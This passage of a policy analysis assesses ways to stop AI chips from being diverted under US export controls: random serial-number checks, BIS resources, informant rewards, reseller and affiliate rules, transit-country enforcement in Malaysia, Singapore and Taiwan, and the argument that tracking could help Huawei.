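Avellar and Grunewald suggest a way to check chips without visiting the site. Officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or another approved office. Data centres already replace chips that fail, about 0.45 percent a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, so an occasional request would add little work.

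Random selection is powerful even with small samples. If a share *m* of a company's chips is missing, the chance that *n* requests include at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If 10 percent of the chips were missing, 30 requests would expose the problem about 96 percent of the time. If 37 percent were missing, the share Nvidia initially could not locate at Megaspeed, ten requests would do so 99 percent of the time. The method needs staff who can recognise a swapped label and a registry of serial numbers, which Huizenga's version would allow but not require the department to create.

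Any system of inspections can also miss undeclared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency once concentrated on the sites that governments had declared, and so missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s. An auditor who checks every chip at a registered data centre in Johor may likewise miss chips kept in an undeclared warehouse next door.

### BIS's resources

BIS has to carry out most of these measures with a small budget. It received about $191 million in fiscal 2025 to cover all dual-use goods and all countries. The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. The company at the centre of the Super Micro case spent more than five times the requested amount on servers in two years. As recently as 2025, one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

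Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would leave BIS short of resources, partly because its technology is outdated. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do much of the checking. This could quickly increase the number of inspections, but if exporters choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient. BIS could reduce this incentive by assigning the auditors itself.

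Nobody has published an estimate of how many diversions an additional end-use check prevents. In the best-known recent check, BIS and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until seventeen months later.

### Rewards for informants

People inside a scheme usually know about it long before inspectors do. In one account of the Toshiba case, an employee of the trading company exposed the sale. A logistics worker who repacks servers in unmarked boxes may suspect diversion but have little to gain from reporting it.

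The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that their information brings in. An informant would earn $25 million to $76 million from a fine as large as the $252 million that Applied Materials paid in 2026, but at most about $280,000 from the average recent fine over exports to Russia, which was less than $1 million. The incentive depends on BIS imposing large fines and collecting them, which is difficult when the offender is a shell company in Hong Kong. There is no evidence yet that rewards have reduced chip smuggling.

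### Resellers and majority-owned affiliates

Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many go through server makers, a few large distributors and a much larger number of small resellers. If a reseller diverts chips without the earlier sellers' knowledge, the reseller bears the liability. BIS can fine a foreign reseller without another government's help, but US prosecutors usually need an extradition to put its owner on trial.

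Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters check high-risk customers more thoroughly, using software that searches company filings for links to restricted organisations. They rate the measure's effectiveness as medium. The software could show that a new Singapore firm shares directors with a blacklisted one, but it would not identify a genuine company that had agreed to order on someone else's behalf, as prosecutors allege a Japanese company did for Megaspeed. The check also happens before the sale, so it cannot detect a later transfer.

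The rule on majority-owned affiliates addresses a simpler evasion, in which a listed company buys through a subsidiary with another name. The 50 percent threshold applies to the combined stakes of all listed owners, so if one listed company holds 30 percent of a firm and another holds 25 percent, sellers need a licence to supply the firm. Sellers therefore have to check who owns a buyer as well as its name, which can be slow and expensive when the buyer is a private company in a place with poor public records.

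BIS suspended the rule until January 2027 after only about six weeks, too short a time to show any effect on chip sales. Even in force, the rule would catch only owners who appear in some record, so a front company officially owned by a broker's cousin would pass.

### Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

Officers in transit countries need an offence under their own law before they can search a warehouse or stop a lorry. In July 2025, Malaysia created one by requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export US-made AI chips or send them through the country. A smuggler who hides servers among other goods now breaks Malaysian law, regardless of whether the shipment violates US rules.

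In 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men under the country's ordinary fraud law, reportedly because of evidence that chips were going from Singapore to DeepSeek, according to Transformer. Fraud charges suit these cases because the buyer usually has to lie to the supplier about who will use the servers. They do not cover a company that tells the supplier the truth at the time of purchase and later decides to let someone else use the servers.

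Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted customers in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them. That closes a gap for direct sales, but it would have done little about the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, because Huawei was not the customer named on the order. The smuggling indictment in Keelung suggests that Taiwanese prosecutors are also paying more attention to servers.

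There is little evidence that these measures have reduced the flow of chips. Malaysia's two reported seizures in 2026 were worth about $25 million together, less than 1 percent of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade in 2024 and 2025. The seizures show that Malaysian officers are finding some shipments, but also that smugglers were still using the route a year after the permit began. If enforcement in Malaysia improves, the trade may move to other countries. C4ADS found some shipments through India. Johnson reported that the November rule added licence requirements for five countries, and India is not one of them.

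### Would tighter rules help Huawei?

Opponents of tracking argue that it could drive foreign customers away from American chips. A data-centre company that dislikes reporting its chips' location to the US government, or fears that tracking will lead to remote control, could buy from Huawei. Each sale would bring Huawei revenue and more developers who know its software. The government would also lose influence over the customer, because it cannot track or restrict chips that contain no US technology. In July 2025 industry groups warned Congress that the measures could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals".

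Huawei has few chips to sell and cannot yet meet demand even in China, so a Malaysian operator that turned down Nvidia would probably wait a long time for a slower product. A location check also costs very little and does not slow the chip, so it gives an honest buyer much less reason to switch suppliers than a refused licence would.

Tracking could make American chips easier to buy. IAPS argues that reliable location checks would reduce the need for licence requirements on whole countries. Under Huizenga's version, the Commerce Department would be asked to consider looser rules on destinations for chips that have these checks. A data centre operator in Johor that now waits months for a licence might accept a few messages a day from a landmark server in exchange for faster approval. If the government adds tracking but keeps all the licence requirements, that benefit disappears, and the opponents'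 argument will become stronger as Huawei's output grows.
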